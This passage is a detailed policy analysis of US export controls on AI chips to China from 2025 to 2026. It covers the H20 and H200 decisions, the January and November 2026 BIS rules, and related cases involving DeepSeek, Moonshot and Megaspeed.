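On January 20, before R1 attracted attention, Trump ordered the Commerce and State Departments to review the whole export control system. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the select committee, used that review to seek tighter chip controls. In a letter of January 29, they asked Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, to consider controlling the H20 and similar chips (House Select Committee on China, 2025). They also wanted strict licensing for countries such as Singapore, which accounted for 22% of Nvidia's most recent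 quarterly revenue, unless those countries acted against the reshipment of chips to China.

They wrote that DeepSeek's new model had "made extensive use" of the H20. They cited Heim's blog post, which doesn't support that claim. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek had trained on H800s, and they discussed the H20 as a chip that remained available and was good for running models. The SemiAnalysis estimate, published two days after the letter, is some evidence that DeepSeek owned H20s, but it doesn't establish which model the chips helped to build.

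Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, made a similar complaint at his Senate confirmation hearing in late January. He said DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls, and he promised to be tough about it. His testimony is stronger evidence of what officials thought than the letter, because he would soon be in charge of BIS.

In late March BIS added about 80 organizations to the Entity List, more than 50 of them Chinese. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had announced the Wu Dao 2.0 model in 2021, and subsidiaries of Inspur, the customer in Intel's blocked supercomputer sale. BIS linked the AI and supercomputing organizations to China's military. It had already listed another developer of AI models, Zhipu, in January. BIS did not list DeepSeek, which would have been the obvious choice if officials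 had wanted to respond to the success of a particular model.

Meanwhile, Chinese demand for the H20 was growing. In early April, The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth. *The H20 Problem* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that this would buy about 1.3 million chips, enough to more than double the number of H20s in China.

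On April 9 NPR reported that, after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, the administration had backed off a plan to restrict the H20. Nvidia says the government told it the same day that the chip needed an export license. The administration may have changed its mind, or the report may have been about a draft rule while officials prepared a letter to Nvidia. On April 14 the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, and the company disclosed it to investors the next day. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

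The requirement applied to exports to China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*, it also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The published chip limits at the time covered neither measure, and BIS used both to restrict the H20 without publishing a rule. The Commerce Department said AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips also needed licenses.

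### Supercomputers or DeepSeek?

Nvidia wrote that the government had cited the risk that customers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. The 2022 supercomputer control already applied to chips as slow as the H20, so BIS could act immediately by telling Nvidia that its sales carried this risk.

The Institute for Progress had calculated how the rule might apply to the H20. The chip performs 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, an Nvidia number format, so about 2,700 of them reach the rule's threshold of 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. The think tank estimated that they would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the rule's volume limit. To stay under the performance threshold, the three Chinese buyers would have had to spread their 1.3 million chips over almost 500 separate clusters.

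This calculation slightly favors the case for a ban because it uses TF32, a format with only 19 bits. In full 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 performs 44 trillion operations per second, so a supercomputer would need about 4,500 chips. The choice of format makes little difference for an order of 1.3 million chips, but it matters for IFP's claim that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke the same rule. By Nvidia's ratings, the cluster's 2,048 H800s reach about 1,000 petaflops in TF32 but only about 137 in full 32-bit arithmetic, which is under the limit.

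IFP also argued that Tencent had probably already built a supercomputer from H20s, because the company's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mention the chip. Those instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage than the main training, so they don't show how large a cluster Tencent had. IFP's paper can't have prompted the government's decision, because it came out on April 15, six days after the government first notified Nvidia.

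The official reason for restricting the H20 overlaps with the political argument about DeepSeek, because the 2022 definition of a supercomputer can cover a large AI data center full of H20s, whatever it is used for. An official worried about more Chinese models like DeepSeek's could therefore use the supercomputer rule while staying close to its text. But the Commerce Department did not say that this was the concern. Its spokesperson mentioned only the president's directive to protect national and economic security.

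Several facts suggest that DeepSeek affected the decision. Lutnick had complained about the company's chips before he took office. The requirement covered memory bandwidth, which advocates of a ban had emphasized after R1's release. DeepSeek also increased demand for H20s, which contributed to the large orders that made the decision urgent.

The restriction had other possible causes. In December 2023, long before R1, Raimondo had threatened to control chips designed to fall just under the limits. Relations with China were also deteriorating quickly, and on April 9, the day of the notice, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. DeepSeek most plausibly affected the timing, by giving officials a reason to close a gap they had left open for more than a year.

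### The select committee's report

The committee published its own report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on April 16. In the press release *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee called DeepSeek a serious national security threat, citing censorship in the model's answers and the transfer of American users' data to China. It also wrote that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia processors and might have obtained them by getting around US export controls.

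The report took the number from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025), so it did not add an independent count. The number also overstates the possible evasion, because by SemiAnalysis's breakdown only the H100s, about 10,000 chips, were always illegal to sell to China. To learn more, the committee asked Nvidia about its customers in 11 Asian countries.

It also accused DeepSeek of unlawfully distilling American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Guo and colleagues wrote that the base version of V3 learned only from web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said DeepSeek had not included them on purpose. Restricting the H20 would do little to prevent distillation, because a developer can collect another model's answers without owning advanced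 chips.

The government notified Nvidia of the H20 requirement a week before the committee released its report, and Nvidia disclosed the requirement the day before the release, so the published report came too late to influence the decision. The committee's January letter could have had some effect, and officials may have seen the report's findings early. In July 2025 the committee suggested that the report had influenced the decision, writing in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* that the ban "closely followed" its release.

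### The May 13 package

On May 13, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS planned to rescind it formally and replace it later, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary. The earlier controls stayed in force, so exports of the most advanced chips to China still faced a presumption of denial.

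Dropping the Diffusion Rule loosened the controls only a few months after their supporters had pointed to smuggling as one reason for DeepSeek's success. Heim and Huang had expected the rule to close some of the gaps in the controls. The administration evidently thought that the rule's harm to other countries and American companies outweighed that benefit, or that it could deal with smuggling in other ways.

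BIS published three pieces of guidance the same day. One, on diversion, gave exporters 11 new warning signs, such as a customer who ordered advanced chips only after the October 2022 rule, or who wanted them delivered to a home address. BIS also recommended seven further checks, including finding out whether a customer's ultimate parent was in China.

BIS went further in its guidance on Huawei, writing that the company's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10, a longstanding export rule, bars anyone from buying, selling, using or servicing an item subject to US export rules if they know of a violation connected with it. A company in any country could therefore face penalties for using the chips without authorization. BIS made an exception for people who only wanted to take a chip apart or test it to learn what it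 could do.

The guidance followed from the discovery of TSMC's silicon in an Ascend processor and had little to do with DeepSeek. It also addressed a problem that the H20 requirement created. If Chinese companies could no longer buy H20s, Huawei would have more customers at home and more money to develop its products for sale abroad. The guidance made it riskier for foreign customers to buy them.

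The third document covered the training of AI models for Chinese companies, including on chips that a cloud provider owned in another country. An exporter might now need a license to sell chips to a provider that it knew would use them for this training. A license might also be required if a provider began using chips it already had for this purpose, or if Americans supported the work. BIS also warned that it could put foreign providers on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule.

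The license requirement applied only if the exporter or other party knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company couldn't protect itself by refusing to ask. DeepSeek presented itself as a civilian research company. It could still rent advanced chips abroad to train an ordinary commercial model. The provider would not need a license unless it had reason to expect one of those uses.

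## Controls loosened while Chinese models improved, July 2025 to January 2026

Between July 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, then moved to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Chinese models and chips kept improving over the same months. Officials cited some of that progress, especially Huawei's, as a reason to sell China more American chips.

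### Kimi K2 and the return of the H20

On July 11, 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a language model with openly published weights. It has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. In Moonshot's own tests, K2 solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. An updated version of DeepSeek's V3 solved 38.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 73%.

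Three days later, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it of licenses. The administration had restricted the chip only three months earlier. It kept the license requirement in place and published no rule, so BIS never had to explain the change in the Federal Register.

K2 almost certainly did not cause the reversal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump at the White House the day before the model came out. K2 also provided little evidence about the H20, because Moonshot trained it on H800s. Training on 15.5 trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than V3 required, but K2 was a better model.

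K2 is still a useful counterexample to the idea that strong Chinese models reliably lead to tighter controls. It was a strong model that came out in the week of the decision, and there is no public sign that it made officials hesitate.

Trade talks explain the timing better. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had agreed to the H20 sales as part of a deal on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip. The H20 was still as suitable for a Chinese supercomputer as it had been in April, when the government cited that risk.

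Moolenaar objected that the H20 had "played a significant role in the rise" of companies like DeepSeek, according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*. He had made a similar claim in his January letter, and there was still little public evidence for it.

### Selling chips to slow Huawei

Lutnick, who had complained in January about DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips, now said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that leaving the Chinese market to Huawei would give the company the money and scale to compete abroad.

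The argument relies partly on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which most AI developers use and which doesn't run on Huawei's Ascend processors. A company that moves to Ascend has to rewrite and retune much of its code, and in the process it finds faults that Huawei can fix for the next customer. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, fewer of them will do this work. Sales to China also give Nvidia money to spend on research. Huang called China a $50 billion opportunity, according to Fortune (2025). He later said that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

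Opponents replied that China's real problem was a shortage of computing power, which American chips would relieve. Whether they are right depends on whether production or demand limits Huawei's sales. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million AI chips in a year and Huawei can make 800,000. If Nvidia sells them 1 million, they still want 2 million more, so Huawei still sells every chip it makes. Nvidia's chips then add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei, which would lose sales only if it could make more chips than its customers wanted.

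The evidence mostly supports the opponents on this point, at least for the next few years. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. Huawei also depended on foreign memory and TSMC dies, neither of which it could legally replace. The software argument is harder to dismiss because habits can outlast a shortage, but a company that can't get enough chips of any kind has good reason to learn to use both Nvidia's and Huawei's.

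### A share of the revenue

In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China. He called the H20 "obsolete", according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308.

Nvidia's payment did not reduce any security risk from selling the H20, such as its possible use in designing weapons. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

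The legal basis for taking a share of chip revenue was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging fees in connection with license applications. Nvidia warned investors that a request for a percentage of its revenue "may subject us to litigation", Fortune reported.

The Chinese government was not eager for the chips either. At the end of July, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to customers based in China in its second quarter, according to *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* (Paoli, 2025), but that quarter ended in late July, too soon after the reversal to show much. The following quarter is better evidence. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer,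 said in November that the company had been unable to do any meaningful business in China, according to Oninvest's *Nvidia reported record revenue and beat Wall Street expectations. AI stocks rose*.

### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

BIS did tighten one important control during this period. On September 29, 2025, it extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organizations, even if BIS had not named it. Exporters had to add up the holdings of all listed owners, so a business owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another faced the same restrictions as those owners.

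The rule partly fixed the weakness of listing companies by name. A listed company could no longer get around its listing by setting up a new subsidiary, but it could still use a company whose ownership it concealed or one in which it held only 49%. BIS presented the rule as closing a loophole and did not connect it to any Chinese AI model.

The affiliates rule was in effect for six weeks. On October 9 China announced much broader controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10.

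The administration gave up the rule, at least temporarily, because China had found something it could withhold in return. The evidence that listed companies used subsidiaries had not weakened between September and November.

### Huawei's systems and the H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the government received 25% of the revenue, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. He promised the same terms to AMD, Intel and other American companies. The deal did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Trump said he had told Xi and that Xi had responded positively.

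Bloomberg reported that officials had decided the sales carried little risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. They pointed to the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. By Huawei's ratings, it reaches about 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's best system of 72 Blackwell chips.

Huawei achieved this with more than five times as many processors and about four times the electricity. Its engineers had done impressive work in connecting the processors, but each system needed hundreds of them, and China had trouble making them. The comparison showed that a Chinese company could buy a powerful system from Huawei, but not that Huawei could supply enough of these systems.

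Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's 910C. By the manufacturers' ratings, the H200 has about 27% more processing speed and 50% more memory bandwidth. But in a December letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar described H200s as "generations beyond" China's domestic capabilities (Moolenaar (2025)). Both descriptions can be defended because the 910C relied on foreign silicon and memory, which makes it a better guide to what Huawei could design than to what Chinese factories could produce.

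### How much stronger the H200 is

The table uses the manufacturers' ratings and includes AMD's MI325X, which BIS named alongside the H200 in the January 2026 rule.

| | H20 | H200 | MI325X | Limit in the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 | about 20,900 | Below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 6,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 141 | 256 | None |
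| Link speed (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 896 | None |

The H200 has about 6.7 times the H20's processing power but only 20% more memory bandwidth, so the difference matters most for training. If the chips reached the same fraction of their rated speed as DeepSeek's H800s did, the main training run for DeepSeek's V3 would take about 54 days on 2,048 H200s and about a year on 2,048 H20s. For one user running a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, memory bandwidth limits the H200 to 69 tokens per second and the H20 to 57.

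Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the H200 decision reduced the gap between the best American chip and the best one Nvidia could export to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They calculated the same gap for the original 2022 rule, which allowed exports of the H800, a chip with the same processing speed as the H200. The administration was in effect again allowing a level of processing power that BIS had judged too high in October 2023. The H200 also has faster links and memory than the H800.

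The improvement was smaller per dollar, because an H200 costs much more than an H20. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the decision into a final rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. For exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, the rule moved chips below both limits in the table from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The limits seem to have been set around AMD's MI325X rather than Nvidia's H200, since the MI325X is less than 1% below the processing limit and the H200 is about 25% below it. Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

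To qualify for the new review, an exporter has to meet several conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in the rule:

- **Supply:** The exporter certifies that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or divert foundry capacity from chips for them.
- **Volume:** Total exports of the product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States, measured by TPP.
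- **Use:** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no barred party will get remote access.
- **Customers:** The buyer describes its security and customer checks. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests each shipment there. It can test a sample instead of every chip.

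The volume cap is based on shipments to American customers from the product's first commercial sale in the United States up to the date of the application. If American customers had received 1 million H200s by that date, Nvidia could export up to 500,000. An older product that has sold well therefore has a high cap. Each product has its own cap, so the rule does not limit the total computing power China can import.

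The supply condition could be more restrictive if BIS enforced it strictly. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so a new order of H200s for China might use capacity that could have gone to Blackwell chips for American customers. Nvidia could avoid this problem by selling H200s it already had.

The conditions on use are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier argument about military-civil fusion, because the agency now relied on exporters and Chinese buyers to tell civilian uses from military ones. But it did bar companies renting out the chips from transferring the weights of a model trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

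BIS kept a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries and for shipments to China from outside the United States. Tencent, for example, could apply to use H200s in China under easier terms than in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave little explanation for the change. It wrote that the action would protect the benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions would help ensure China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. This is a much weaker aim than the "as large of a lead as possible" that Sullivan wanted in 2022. In the press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

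### The 25% tariff

At the same time, the administration imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The tariff used the same performance limits as the export rule and exempted chips for uses such as American data centers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

This tariff probably solved the legal problem that the August arrangement had created. Nvidia had to bring its chips from Taiwan into the United States for testing, where the government could charge an import duty. ArentFox Schiff suggested that this let the government collect its 25% without charging a fee for a license. The requirement to export from the United States makes more sense as a way to collect the duty than as a security measure, since a laboratory in Taiwan could have tested the chips.

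### What reached China

The US government approved many more chips than China received. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number exporters had requested. The figures come from license records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

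The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military, and they accounted for 31% of the approved chips. McGuire, the former official who had testified in favor of strong controls, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon's list is separate from the export rules' definition of a military user, so the approvals did not necessarily break the January rule.

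China's government was the main obstacle to delivery. When the rule came out, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that Sacks had already said China was rejecting the H200. By May the United States had cleared about ten buyers, but none had received any chips. In July Beijing was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to temporarily ease a shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

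Kessler told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent were among the first to receive H200s, under import licenses that China granted case by case. Most of the chips the US had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

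Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. On November 17, a day after BIS issued its remote access rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

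Neither side's prediction has had a proper test, because Nvidia sold China too few H200s to transform the country's AI industry or to take much of the market from Huawei. The import limits do reveal a flaw in the case for selling, because American officials could permit the sales but Beijing decided how much of the market to reserve for Huawei.

### Congress and the evidence about Huawei

At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that lawmakers and witnesses also played down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. Mast thought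 China probably would overtake it if China could buy Nvidia's chips freely. A week later, his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

The two sides had switched how they usually described China. Supporters of strict controls, who had often warned about Chinese advances, now emphasized how far behind Chinese chips were, while the administration emphasized how good they had become. If Huawei was weak, there was a case for strict controls, because American chips would give China something it could not get elsewhere. The administration's description supported allowing sales, since withholding American chips would only cost Nvidia sales if Huawei was strong.

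Better measurements could settle part of this disagreement, especially how many processors Huawei could make without foreign parts, but not how much a rare-earth deal was worth. Policy changes followed the trade talks more closely than any new finding about Chinese AI. The administration restricted the H20 as tariffs rose in April 2025, allowed it again during negotiations over magnets, and dropped the affiliates rule as part of a truce. The introduction of the affiliates rule fits this pattern less well, because BIS issued it while the two governments were still negotiating.

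Moolenaar had asked Lutnick for a briefing by January 15, 2026, on the evidence behind the H200 decision. BIS's rule took effect that day. Its published explanation does not mention Huawei or compare the H200 with any Chinese chip.

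## Kimi K3, Megaspeed and the remote access rule of November 2026

In July 2026 the White House's science director accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips and copying from an American model to build its new language model, Kimi K3. By mid-November officials were also under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. US investigators suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On November 16 BIS released a rule restricting remote access, which means using chips in a data center over a network without taking possession of them.

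### Renting chips that Chinese companies could not buy

Until November 2026, Chinese companies generally could not buy Nvidia's best chips anywhere in the world, but they could rent them outside China. BIS had noticed this use of overseas data centers by October 2023 but did not restrict it, partly because of how it interpreted the word "export".

In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 advice that renting out computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export required something to cross a border, such as a machine or a copy of software, and a customer who gets results from a distant computer receives neither.

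Buying chips was different, because the license requirement for Chinese companies also covered their subsidiaries abroad, as BIS reminded exporters in guidance issued in May 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that officials had been examining whether companies were using a loophole to ship advanced chips to such subsidiaries.

Exporters had some reason to be confused, because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had rewritten the license requirements and BIS had stopped enforcing it without removing it from the regulations. Morrison Foerster wrote that this left doubt about which parts of the rule were still valid, including parts that restated older guidance.

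The May reminder did not cover renting chips. Reports earlier in 2026 had described Chinese developers training models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let them buy. Buying the chips through a subsidiary without a license would have broken the rules, but renting them from a foreign company was usually legal.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released K3 in mid-July 2026, a year after K2. Stan's phrase that it "rattled Silicon Valley" describes the reaction to K3 better than its ability. A little more is known about a later version, K3.1 Pro, which beat Amazon's Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). But Ergo was well behind the best American models. It passed 65% of the tasks on a coding test run by Amazon, compared with 85% for Anthropic's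 Claude Opus 5.5.

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product. He added that Moonshot had accessed other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". According to Stan, he also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of breaching US export rules and American developers' terms of service.

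The two claims about chips have different legal consequences. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, the seller needed a US license wherever the servers were, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. If Moonshot only rented GB300s from a company in Thailand, the rules at the time generally allowed it. The main exceptions were illegally exported chips and training that the provider knew was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Part of what Kratsios called a violation may therefore have been lawful.

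The word "likely" also leaves open which chips Moonshot used for K3. Kratsios named a specific product and country, so he probably had information the government did not publish, but outsiders can't judge how good it was.

Even so, a senior White House official had named the developer, the chip and a country where the developer had used it. This was a closer official link between a Chinese model and a gap in the controls than the poorly supported claims about DeepSeek's H20s in 2025.

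### How much distillation could explain

Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3, and the dates partly support the company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), about five weeks before K3 came out. The main training of DeepSeek's V3, a smaller model than K2, had taken about 54 days. Fable's answers therefore probably came too late to have much influence on K3's main training.

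However, five weeks could be enough for a final stage of training, which can make a big difference. By DeepSeek's estimates, turning V3 into R1 cost only about 5% as much as training V3. Both sides could be partly right if Moonshot built most of K3 on its own and then used Fable's answers to improve it at the end.

Anthropic's records of who had sent Fable unusually many questions would be better evidence of deliberate copying than a comparison of the two models' answers. Models can resemble each other without such copying if they learn from the same web pages, some of which contain text written by other models.

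The two accusations also conflict as evidence about export controls. The more K3's ability comes from Fable, the less it indicates about how many chips Moonshot had.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, however, concluded from K3 that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, Stan reported. Nvidia would gain from such a policy, but in 2025 the administration had made much the same argument for chip sales.

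### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. This did not in itself violate US export rules, but investigators suspected the company of letting advanced Nvidia chips go to China.

The Commerce and Justice Departments described the case in a joint statement on November 16, quoted in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company. The Justice Department then took over as the lead agency in a criminal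 investigation.

Singapore's government confirmed in November 2026 that it too had investigated Megaspeed. The investigation concerned possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy about 300,000 chips. Nobody has published good evidence of how many reached China, and there is no public finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

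### The dispute over delay, and Huang's resignation

In the week before the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. The joint statement does little to rebut this criticism. Commerce was investigating by 2024, but the only step in the statement that stopped any sales was Nvidia's own decision in June 2025. An order from BIS could also have covered other sellers, such as companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips.

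President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood "both sides of it", ABC News reported. This is unusually direct evidence that the government might hold back a control for diplomatic reasons, even though diversion had been suspected since 2024. But Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, and Lutnick may have had others.

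Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the same week as Bessent's remarks, after scrutiny of his personal relationship with Alice Huang. Policymakers were examining whether she was a Chinese government asset, which Jensen Huang disputes. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. Its board, citing input from the US government, said his return posed no national security risk, and Trump claimed credit for the reinstatement, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

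On December 3 Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

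Huang's testimony came too late to affect the rule, but it will make it harder for the industry to argue that smuggling is only theoretical.

### What the rule requires

BIS's 132-page rule took effect on November 19, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order had changed the government's terminology. The rule is not limited to models of superhuman ability.

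The rule's main provision is an end-use control. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold for "significant volume" at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000.

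The BIS rule still controls the chips, and it makes their legal status depend on who will use them. It does not treat remote access itself as an export, though some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe it that way. Wiley's lawyers concluded that BIS had narrowed its 2009 position considerably without abandoning it.

The control also applies after delivery, because US export rules treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. Suppose a Japanese company buys 5,000 H200s to serve Japanese customers, which does not require a license under this control. It can later rent 500 of them, a total of about 7.9 million TPP, to a Chinese developer and still not need one. Renting the developer 300 more would raise the total to about 12.6 million TPP and require a license.

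BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that are networked to work as a single system, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. Morrison Foerster noted that a company with several sites must work out whether BIS would treat them as one, and expected this to be a major subject of public comments.

The rule also covers indirect access, so a data center cannot rely on a reseller's nationality if the reseller's customers are Chinese. Another provision covers American chips built into foreign products, however small their share of the product's value.

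The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications under this control case by case, but in January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' own data centers abroad. BIS said in its press release that it was bringing protections for remote access further into line with those for physical shipments. But a Chinese company may still find it easier to rent advanced chips abroad than to buy them for its own data center there.

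The rule also does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data center. BIS describes the control as covering overseas data centers, and a chip that stays in the United States is not exported.

In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill to extend export controls directly to remote access. He told the House that existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill, but BIS acted before the bill became law. That is probably why the agency built its rule around shipments and transfers of chips.

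### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

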